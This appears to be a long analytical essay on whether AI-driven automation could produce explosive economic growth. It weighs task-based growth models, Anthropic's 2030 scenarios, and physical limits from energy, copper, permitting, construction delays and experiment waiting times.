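The assumption that nobody moves suits the first months after a breakthrough. Lawyers and programmers can't become nurses or electricians overnight, but many could within several years. Jones and Tonetti treat their formula as a warm-up exercise, and their full model lets labour concentrate on the remaining tasks. The assumption that everything moves is too generous, since an office block or a legal database is little help with nursing. Over a decade or two, the actual effect is probably between the results of the two formulas, and closer to the second for labour than for equipment.

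These are one-time increases in the level of output, so the growth rate also depends on how long they take. A hundredfold increase over ten years means average growth of 58% a year, but if it takes more than about 18 years, the average falls below the 30% threshold. Automating all cognitive work, with σ at 0.3 and everyone free to move, would raise output by about 79%. Average growth would reach 30% a year only if the whole change happened within just over two years.

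Erdil and Besiroglu call this argument less robust than their others. Assuming infinite productivity exaggerates the gain. If AI added only nine times the existing input to every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. They also see no reason within the argument for f to be below, say, 25%. With f at 25% and σ at 0.5, the gain falls from a hundredfold to sixteenfold.

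### Three long-run cases

In the long run, the number of tasks that machines can do is likely to change. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possibilities:

| What happens to automation | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Machines never do some tasks, say 5% | Falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks |
| Machines do every task by some date | Explosive |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Steady or explosive, depending on the numbers |

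Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If machines never learned such tasks, growth would end up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

A permanent limit rules out lasting explosive growth, but the economy could still grow explosively for a while before reaching it. They estimate that machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 and that capital received 42% of income. Their model's equations imply that raising the machines' share of tasks to 95% and making machines infinitely productive would multiply output per worker by about 8.5, even if people got no better at anything. That increase would be explosive growth if it took eight years, but 4.4% a year if it took fifty.

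If machines take over every task, growth accelerates as they become more productive, just as in the earlier models of full automation.

The third case, in which people always keep some work but an ever smaller share of it, is harder to predict. Jones and Tonetti find that the outcome depends on a measure of increasing returns that is roughly

Φ = (growth of people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

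The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above one, but if Φ is below one it levels off at Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where n is population growth. For US private business as a whole, the exact calculation uses 0.5% for people's productivity, 1.7% for automation and 3% for output, and gives a Φ of 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth would be 19%, although the simulated economy takes far longer than a century to get there. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry, at about 4% a year, Φ would be about 2.

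These results are sensitive to σ. If σ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the approximate formula and the other figures for private business stay the same, Φ increases to 1.3 and growth explodes.

### How replaceable are the remaining tasks?

Economists have mostly estimated σ between capital and labour, and they nearly always find values below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 literature survey by Gechert and colleagues, who argue for an average of 0.3, and two newer studies with ranges of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on Knoblach and colleagues' plausible range of 0.45–0.87. Erdil and Besiroglu think σ would have to be below about one-third to block massive increases in output, and Jones and Tonetti's preferred value is just below that.

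Jones and Tonetti use the published estimates of σ between capital and labour differently from Erdil and Besiroglu, treating them as an upper limit. When labour becomes expensive, firms can buy more machines for tasks that machines already do or automate new tasks, and the estimates include both responses. Jones and Tonetti's model counts newly automated tasks separately, so it needs a σ for one task replacing another, which should be lower. Their reasoning seems right, and it also applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, because f already accounts for automation. A σ near the bottom of the published range, or below it, therefore suits both formulas better.

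Evidence from computing also supports a σ below one, though it can't distinguish 0.3 from 0.7. Jones observes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that in US private business, this share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. These figures come from data published in 2024, so they exclude most of the recent spending on AI.

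Jones and Tonetti also calculate how productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 would have disappeared. This shows how much weak links could matter, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because the calculation assumes a σ of 0.3. With σ at 0.1, the minimum loss is 57%. The calculation also relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines were doing in each decade.

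All these estimates come from economies where no major input suddenly became almost free, and people may find more ways around a scarce task when they have decades to do it. Even Baumol's quintet shows this. Five musicians still need half an hour to play the piece, but millions of people can hear the recording. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity spectacularly.

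Jones and Tonetti would describe such changes as new procedures for an old task. Their example is farmers, who tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In this framework, better long-run substitutes count as more automation, and σ can stay low. A low σ is therefore compatible with fast growth if machines keep becoming able to do more of the remaining tasks. The number of tasks that will resist automation matters at least as much as σ, and it can't be inferred from historical estimates of σ.

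### Work that growth can do without

Some work might stay human without slowing growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth needs, from supplementary work, which growth can do without. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates his definition of a bottleneck as a task for which unlimited growth in output requires either unlimited amounts of the task or an unlimited rise in the value of doing a little more of it.

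Electricity supply is probably a bottleneck, because a growing economy would need ever more of it or pay almost any price for another unit. Hand-made furniture probably isn't one, because an economy can keep growing with a fixed number of cabinetmakers and without the price of a chair rising forever. Baumol's stately homes probably weren't a bottleneck either, since economic growth continued as they disappeared.

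Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence lets computing power do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck, because the value of removing one eventually exceeds any finite cost. Some supplementary work may remain exclusively human. Output then grows with the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income falls to zero. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because computing power would go to more important things, such as reducing existential risks.

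People receive about two-thirds of income in Aghion and colleagues' model while doing almost none of the tasks, whereas in Restrepo's they may keep many tasks but earn almost none of the income. Both models can't be right about the same work, because wages should rise with output if people's remaining tasks are essential, but stay close to the cost of the computing power that could replace them if those tasks are supplementary. Some jobs could also stay human because customers prefer a person. Whether those jobs limit growth depends on how much of their income people want to spend on them.

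Restrepo's conclusion depends on his assumption that machines can do every essential task at some finite cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds essential physical tasks that would cost an infinite amount to automate. People then keep doing essential work even if computing power is unlimited. If computing power is limited, a large but finite cost can have the same effect, so Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe his results as predictions about a world with abundant computing. A robot that could rewire old buildings at a thousand times an electrician's wage would satisfy Restrepo's assumption, but electricians would keep doing the work until the robot became cheaper or their wages rose.

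## How fast would growth rise if automation spread task by task?

If machines take over tasks one by one, growth depends on how quickly they do so. Jones and Tonetti measured that pace in the United States since 1950 and projected it forward. In their projections, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but approaches 10% by 2040 if every industry improves as fast as computer manufacturing has. In a different model, built by economists at the AI company Anthropic, growth could reach 15% by 2030. The figures differ mainly because the models assume different speeds of automation.

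### Measuring past automation

Total factor productivity (TFP) in US private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti split that growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus the rate of any efficiency gains that apply to all production. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

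In this accounting, automating a task doesn't immediately raise output. A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself leaves the cost unchanged. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. For example, a combine harvester that barely beats hand threshing in its first year raises output mainly through the better models that follow.

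To estimate the two parts, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. On average, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. The method is rough. For example, the printed instructions for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

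The rest is arithmetic. The efficiency of labour, which they infer from output per worker and labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. Part of this came from automation itself, because the same workers could concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, that effect is 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year. This leaves −0.1% for the baseline, so machines must account for all the growth:

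1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines therefore improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti also studied separately, the lead ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. These figures are minimums because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs. They base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines.

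The low figure for people is plausible. Jones and Tonetti say that a graduate today without a computer is probably only a little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950 was.

Machines' lead also explains the earlier finding that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 87% of later TFP growth. Machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but their output would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went to it, and machines' share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed 20% of TFP growth in the computer industry and 57% in the car industry. These losses are smaller partly because they had less time to build up.

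Both results depend heavily on two inputs:

| Assumption | Machines' minimum lead (points a year) | Minimum TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (preferred) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half of ChatGPT's automation rate | 0.1 | Not given |

A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying because if ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, the evidence no longer shows that machines improve much faster than people, and the baseline could explain nearly all the growth.

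Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have already changed. The figures above come from the March version. The January 2026 version used a slightly different measure and put machines' lead at 5 points or more. In February, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar they gave, attributed around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the ChatGPT queries many times to estimate the margin of error, but repetition won't reveal a bias that all the answers share.

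### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop between automation and research. If Q is the stock of ideas and R is research spending, then

growth rate of Q = constant × R ÷ Q³

so doubling the stock of ideas makes further progress eight times as hard. In the slower of their two projections, each 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 4.1% more productive but people only 0.5% more productive. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output. A constant share of output goes to research, so research spending rises too and produces more ideas.

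The slower projection treats AI as a continuation of past automation and keeps machines' lead at 3.6 points. Growth in income per person starts at 2% and takes until 2075 to reach 2.5%. Income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth.

In the faster projection, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. A simple hyperbolic curve with the same initial growth and increasing returns would reach infinity in 23 years, but the simulation takes almost 40. Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow explosion to weak links.

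Growth is already below the faster projection, which begins at 4.2% in 2020. US output per person grew by only 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the same acceleration began in 2026 instead, growth would approach 10% in about 2046.

A later version of the study seems to include a somewhat faster scenario. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply published in July, cites one called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than in the scenarios Jones considers.

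### Does the list of tasks have an end?

Jones and Tonetti run each projection for all three of their long-run cases, with people keeping 3% of tasks in the case where some stay human forever. In the slower projection, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whichever case is right. After that, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, or begins falling towards 0.5% if they never do the last 3%. So even decades of growth data might not show whether some tasks will stay human forever. If automation is as fast as in the computer industry, the cases diverge before 2060.

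Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, approach the same problem by ranking tasks by complexity. In their model, machines automate tasks in order, starting with the simplest. If the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, machines eventually automate them all and wages collapse. If complexity has no upper limit and automation is slow enough, people can always move to harder tasks, and wages may rise forever. Jones and colleagues cite the paper for a scenario in which output doubles but wages collapse.

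Human brains are finite, so the difficulty of human work probably has a limit. But reaching that limit could take a lot of resources, and people may keep some tasks for reasons other than difficulty, such as laws that require a human judge.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, avoid the problem of the last tasks by stopping at 2030. They also leave out robots, so AI affects only office, sales, professional and management work, which employs about 62% of US workers. Its direct effect on productivity is roughly

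TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and m is the share of people's work that AI can affect. The other two terms are the share of that work for which people actually use AI (d) and the productivity gain each time they use it (a, in logarithms). In the middle scenario this comes to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
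| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that needs no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
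| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year. Even in the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7% the US reached in the fastest year of the 1990s dot-com boom. The extreme scenario's growth rate is logarithmic, equal to 16.6% in ordinary terms. That would meet the 15% rule in the 2026 bet on US growth, but it is only about half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

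All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. Usage data from Anthropic's Claude models suggest that AI can affect 14% of work, and the scenarios assume, based on a Census Bureau survey of firms, that people use it for a tenth of that. AI therefore takes part in about 1.4% of all work. In the extreme scenario, this share rises to 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

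Most of the extra output in that scenario comes from more capital. AI more than doubles productivity wherever it is used, which raises TFP by 13%. But it also does 90% of that work without a person, so firms need far more computers and other equipment, and the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. Because AI use follows an S-shaped curve that steepens after 2027, much of the increase in output comes near the end of the scenario, which raises growth to 15%.

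This much investment is hard to believe. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of output, so a 56% increase is worth almost two years of GDP. Adding it in three and a half years would take more than half of GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment. Foreign investors could provide some of the money, and cheaper chips would reduce the cost. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital is flexible because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. When they assume that capital responds a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP ends up 21% above its no-AI path instead of 32%. Even this smaller gain would require extra investment of about a third of GDP a year.

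Faster research contributes almost nothing to growth in the extreme scenario. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research spending rises only in line with GDP and ideas take time to accumulate. Any speedup from AI improving itself has to be part of the assumed productivity gains, so the 15% figure is not evidence that such a feedback loop would produce fast growth. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an accompanying guide, acknowledges that the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

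Growth of 15% a year might not last long. The guide says the economy would double every 4.5 years, but AI already does 30% of all work by 2030 in this scenario, and the model caps its share at 62%. Sustaining that rate would require much better AI, robots or faster research.

Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

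Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI and put the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above its no-AI path. The survey mostly shows how much opinions vary, since about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on suitable tasks and 49% expected it to save at least half.

The scenarios barely differ before 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are increasing.

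### Is past automation a good guide?

The two studies are easier to compare if we measure the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Korinek and colleagues' assumptions imply rates of about 0.4% in the modest scenario, 2.4% in the substantial one and 8.6% in the extreme one, before counting new tasks. Jones and Tonetti's historical rates are 1.7% for private business and 4.2% for the computer industry.

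If ordinary automation continued alongside AI, the substantial scenario would have a total automation rate of about 4%, almost the same as the computer industry's. That scenario's growth in 2030 is also similar to that in Jones and Tonetti's faster projection. The extreme scenario would require the whole economy to automate at about two and a half times the computer industry's rate. The comparison is rough because the studies measure tasks differently, but it suggests that the studies differ less on how automation affects growth than on how fast automation will happen.

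Coey doubts that 40 or more years of past data can settle this, because most of the relevant news about AI has come in the last three to five. Jones and Tonetti's data show no general acceleration in automation up to 2023. Automation had slowed slightly in private business since 2000, although it had sped up considerably in software. That is some evidence against assuming that better computers automatically speed up automation everywhere, but it is only weak evidence about AI systems that arrived later.

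Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task. In reality, companies would aim their research at the tasks holding back output, since those would be the most profitable to automate. If electricians became the main constraint on a booming economy, investors would spend heavily on robots that could do wiring. This is a strong objection to a model in which the order of automation is fixed. However, companies have always had reasons to replace expensive workers, so the historical rate already includes some of this effect. Targeted research would raise that rate only if AI made it more successful than it used to be.

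He suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input, which the economy could increase by investing in AI. This would change less than it seems to, because any machine that can do a task is already a complete substitute for a person in the model, and an AI programmer is a very productive machine. Digital workers would raise growth much more only if they could do tasks that still require people in the model.

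AI could also make people better at the tasks they keep. An electrician with an AI assistant might find faults faster even if no robot can do the repair. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection. If some tasks always stay human, raising that figure to 2% would quadruple long-run growth, but growth still wouldn't be explosive.

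Coey's remaining objection is that AI might make ideas easier to find by helping scientists search and combine earlier work, and that the model has no separate process by which AI improves AI. If research difficulty rose with the square of the stock of ideas instead of its cube, the measure of increasing returns in Jones and Tonetti's slower projection would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, above the threshold of 1 at which growth eventually explodes. But by their simple formula, an economy growing at 2% would still be more than a century away from infinite income. For growth to become explosive within a few decades, AI would also have to take over the remaining tasks much faster than machines have in the past.

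## Could mines, land, power and construction keep pace?

Even an economy run entirely by machines would need copper, electricity and land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that automated industry will keep speeding up until natural resources become scarce. If they became scarce within the economy's first few doublings, growth might never become explosive. The Earth has enough land and sunlight for many doublings, but companies would have to open mines and connect power plants far faster than they do now.

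### Stocks, flows and building times

Some inputs, such as land, are fixed in supply. The yearly supply of others, such as mined copper, can grow only so fast. Some equipment, such as power lines, takes years to build however much money is available.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* adds an input in fixed supply, M, to its model of automation. Once machines do everything, output is roughly

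Y = A × K^0.9 × M^0.1

M stands for an input such as land or minerals, and its 10% share of income is an assumption. In a simulation of full automation without M, the economy grows by 18% a year indefinitely. With M, the size of the economy approaches a limit, because each extra machine has less land or ore to work with, until building another isn't worthwhile.

That limit can be very far away. By this formula, multiplying the number of machines by ten reduces output per machine by only 21%. Suppose 5% of an economy's machines wear out each year, and it invests a constant share of its output in machines, enough at first to replace those and increase the total by 30% a year. When it has a hundred times as many machines, the total is still growing by 17% a year. Growth stops only when there are almost 300 million times as many machines as at the start.

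The limit is much closer if machines can't easily replace the scarce input. The formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two at 1. If σ is 0.5, a scarce input that initially earns 10% of income keeps output below ten times its original level. If σ is 0.3, it keeps output below 2.7 times that level. Growth also slows well before output reaches the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, once output reaches five times its original level, it grows only half as fast as the number of machines.

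A limit on yearly supply works differently. If each unit of output needs a certain amount of copper, then approximately

growth of output ≤ growth of copper supply + yearly fall in copper needed per unit

If copper mining can expand by at most 8% a year and manufacturers reduce the copper in each product by 2% a year, the economy can't grow by more than about 10% a year, even if there is enough ore in the ground for centuries.

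Long building times slow growth because money spent on an unfinished mine produces nothing the economy can reinvest. But they don't limit how many projects companies can work on at once. If a mine takes ten years to build and companies start a thousand today, all of them could open in ten years.

### Is there enough land and energy?

Erdil and Besiroglu think land, energy and capital are the most plausible bottlenecks. They estimate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. They conclude that world output could rise about a hundredfold even if land and energy use per unit of output didn't fall. Growth would then be explosive, they argue, if full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise averages 26% a year over 20 years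 and 30% over 17.5 years, so 17.5 years would be a more accurate cutoff.

Total area overstates how much suitable land is available, because some sites, such as ports and city centres, are valuable for their location. But automated factories don't need to be near large numbers of workers, so they could use land that is cheap today.

Erdil and Besiroglu also make a cruder estimate from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold (1.5 orders of magnitude) since early farming, with one major bottleneck along the way, slow population growth. If bottlenecks keep appearing at that rate, the chance of another before growth speeds up a further tenfold is 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40%. After considering specific inputs, they put the chance that one of them blocks explosive growth at 10–33%. The 40% is based on a single past bottleneck, so the physical quantities are better evidence.

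Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply energy use about fourteenfold, from about 20 trillion watts to about 280 trillion, if energy per unit of output didn't change. Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. To supply 280 trillion, solar panels averaging 36 watts per square metre, about a fifth of typical sunlight at ground level, would have to cover 7.8 million square kilometres. That is five times today's built-up area but smaller than the Sahara.

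Making and connecting the panels would be harder than finding the space. Solar power now supplies about 0.3 trillion watts on average. If it kept growing by 27% a year, roughly its pace over the past decade, it would supply just over 3 trillion watts in ten years, about 1% of the requirement. To meet all of it, solar power would have to almost double every year. Other power sources would help, and an economy that grew mainly through software would need less energy than one that grew through steel production, but the supply of new power plants would still be a much tighter limit than sunlight.

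Waste heat would become a problem later. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and 280 trillion watts spread over the Earth's surface is about 0.55 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added so far have a warming effect of roughly 3 watts per square metre. Waste heat would match that after another six or seven years of 30% annual growth. Solar power would make this take longer, since much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

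Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital. The arithmetic above is compatible with this, but it implies that heat would become a problem only after more than a decade of explosive growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models energy demand against limits on supply and waste heat. Because it takes demand growth as given, it can't show how far rising energy prices would slow demand before those limits were reached.

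Copper could run short sooner. If its use also grew by 30% a year, mines would have to produce about 1.3 billion tonnes over the decade, roughly 55 times today's yearly output of 23 million tonnes. *US has second-longest mine development timeline in the world, S&P Global says* puts the copper in US reserves and resources at more than 275 million tonnes, about a fifth of that total. Higher prices would make poorer deposits worth mining, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. But copper is already getting harder to mine. S&P Global (2026), a data company, reports that the average drilling depth for copper has increased by almost 50% since 2010, to about 600 metres, and that ore has generally become less rich.

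### How long do mines and power lines take?

S&P Global measures how long mines take to go from discovery to production. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives timelines for power grids in *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, and the Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) gives the wait for US permits.

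| Project | Typical time | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine | 17.5 years | Discovery to production | S&P Global |
| New power grid | 5–15 years | Planning, permits and construction | IEA |
| US transmission line | 6.5 years | Permit only | Atlantic Council |
| Large power transformer | Up to 4 years | Order to delivery | IEA |
| Gigawatt data centre | 2 years or less | Construction | Epoch AI |

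Digging and building take up a fairly small part of a mine's lead time. For copper, exploration and studies take 12.4 years on average, according to an S&P Global analysis. Mining companies could skip much of that by starting with known deposits. S&P Global (2025) lists 258 major copper discoveries. Of these, 162 have yet to produce anything, and only 17 of those 162 have reached construction.

Permits cause much of the remaining delay. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, reports an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines but almost 30 for 29 mines that haven't opened, and attributes most of the latest delays to permits. The Resolution copper project in Arizona, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred, received its final federal environmental approval in March 2026 but still needs state permits. It may not open until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit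 was discovered. Robots could speed up construction but not settle the dispute over the land.

Manalo also reports that the 30-year figure is five times the lead time of the 1990s. That comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the study covers mines that companies both discovered and opened after 1990, so a mine that opened in 1999 can't have taken more than nine years. Mines still waiting to open are also likely to be the most troubled.

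Mine lead times also vary a lot between countries. The International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* reports averages of 29 years for the United States and roughly 10 for Laos. Even 10 years is long if the economy is to grow fourteenfold in a decade.

Power plants can be built faster than the lines that connect them. New renewable projects take one to five years, according to T&D World's *IEA Study Finds 'the World Must Add or Replace' Almost 50 Million*. EUCI's *Electric grids worldwide are struggling to meet growing demand and new generation* reports that 1,650 gigawatts of wind and solar projects at an advanced stage are waiting for grid connections. Permits are the main cause of delay for transmission lines, but equipment is also scarce. Waiting times for cables and large transformers have almost doubled since 2021, and some direct-current cables take more than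 five years to arrive.

Chip plants are quicker to build than mines. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took about three and a half years to get from groundbreaking to volume production at its first Arizona plant, and under three years at one in Japan.

Construction has also become less productive. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for inflation. Cheap robots would make this matter less, since a contractor could use twice as many. But if part of the decline comes from planning rules and local objections, extra workers of any kind won't reverse that part. The decline would matter more in a fast-growing economy, because construction would make up a larger share of output.

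### What delays do to growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix on delays assumes that actual investment I gradually catches up with what the economy saves:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η × (sY − I)

Y = A × K

Here s is the share of output saved, A is output per unit of capital, and 1/η is the average delay in years. Without a delay, the economy grows at A × s. With one, its long-run growth rate is

(η ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4As ÷ η) − 1)

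If As and η are both 30%, the delay averages 3.3 years and the formula gives growth of 18.5%, the same as in the earlier calculation of AI workers' costs.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula is lenient, because part of each investment becomes useful almost immediately. A half-finished power line carries no electricity. If every project takes exactly D years, the machines that start work today come from the savings of an economy that was smaller by a factor of e^(−gD), so the growth rate g has to satisfy

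g = As × e^(−gD)

The table compares the two formulas. The growth rates are logarithmic, so 69% means doubling every year and 26% corresponds to the usual threshold of 30%.

| Delay | 30% without delay: gradual | 30%: fixed | 69% without delay: gradual | 69%: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 24% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 years | 19% | 18% | 34% | 29% |
| 5 years | 16% | 15% | 29% | 23% |
| 10 years | 13% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
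| 17.5 years | 11% | 8% | 17% | 11% |

Delays have a modest effect on growth only if they are short. An economy that could otherwise double every year would still grow explosively with a fixed delay of three years, but not five years. If everything took as long as opening a copper mine, growth would be about 11% a year.

Most investment doesn't take that long, and companies that expect a boom can start building before it arrives. The average delay might therefore be two or three years. But that average is a good guide only if the economy can make do with little copper until new mines open. Otherwise, the slowest essential project limits how fast the economy can grow.

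### AI computing as a test

AI chips and data centres show how fast a physical industry can expand today. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI finds that signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the chipmaker Nvidia's next generation of chips.

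Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. This supports the objection that industry-wide averages can hide a scarce component, but output still grew much faster than 30% that year.

Part of this growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. The number of TPUs, a type of AI chip, that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their combined computing power doubled. Electricity is a better measure of physical expansion. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 130% growth a year. A one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

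These figures are strong evidence that companies can build very quickly when the returns are high enough, but much weaker evidence that the whole economy could, because the industry is still small. Investment in computing infrastructure was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Six more doublings would bring that share to 90%. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, well under 1% of the energy people use, so data centres can outbid other customers for transformers and electricians. If every industry tried to double each year, they would be bidding against one another. Epoch AI already thinks that speeding up the growth of computing would require dramatic economic changes, since AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

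### Wartime and Chinese expansions

American industry in the Second World War is the best evidence that governments can shorten building times, though its fastest expansions took workers and factories from civilian production. A government that treated AI as a military contest might also override local objections to mines and power lines.

China's growth lasted much longer and included almost every industry. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of around 10% a year, and that there are precedents for around 15% in a single year. They argue that explosive growth would require only twice the 15% rate, and that AI would help build the new factories and equipment. China's electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, growing about 12% a year, so a large country can expand its power supply several times faster than the world does now.

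But China could import copper and iron ore from Chile and Australia, and machines from Germany and Japan, whereas the world as a whole has no outside supplier. Unless governments issued mining permits much faster, most of the copper for the first decade of explosive growth would have to come from existing mines, recycling and deposits that companies have already found.

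## Would experiments and clinical trials take too long?

Developing a new technology can take as long as opening a new mine. Much of research is waiting for cells to divide, patients to get better or worse, crops to ripen or a new alloy to corrode. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for these results. How much this slows growth depends on how much of the waiting is unavoidable and on whether some projects have to finish before others can start.

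### How much time can faster thinking save?

If AI speeds up a share p of a project's time by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it improves. The same law applies to research projects. Suppose a project takes ten years, six of which are unavoidable waiting, so the share of the time that AI can shorten, p, is 0.4. If AI does the other four years' work ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take six years.

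| Speed of the other work | 6 years of waiting | 3 years of waiting | 1 year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 6.04 | 3.04 | 1.04 |
| Infinitely fast | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Once the other work is done at ten times its original speed, increasing that to a hundred times saves about four more months, whereas halving the waiting time saves three years.

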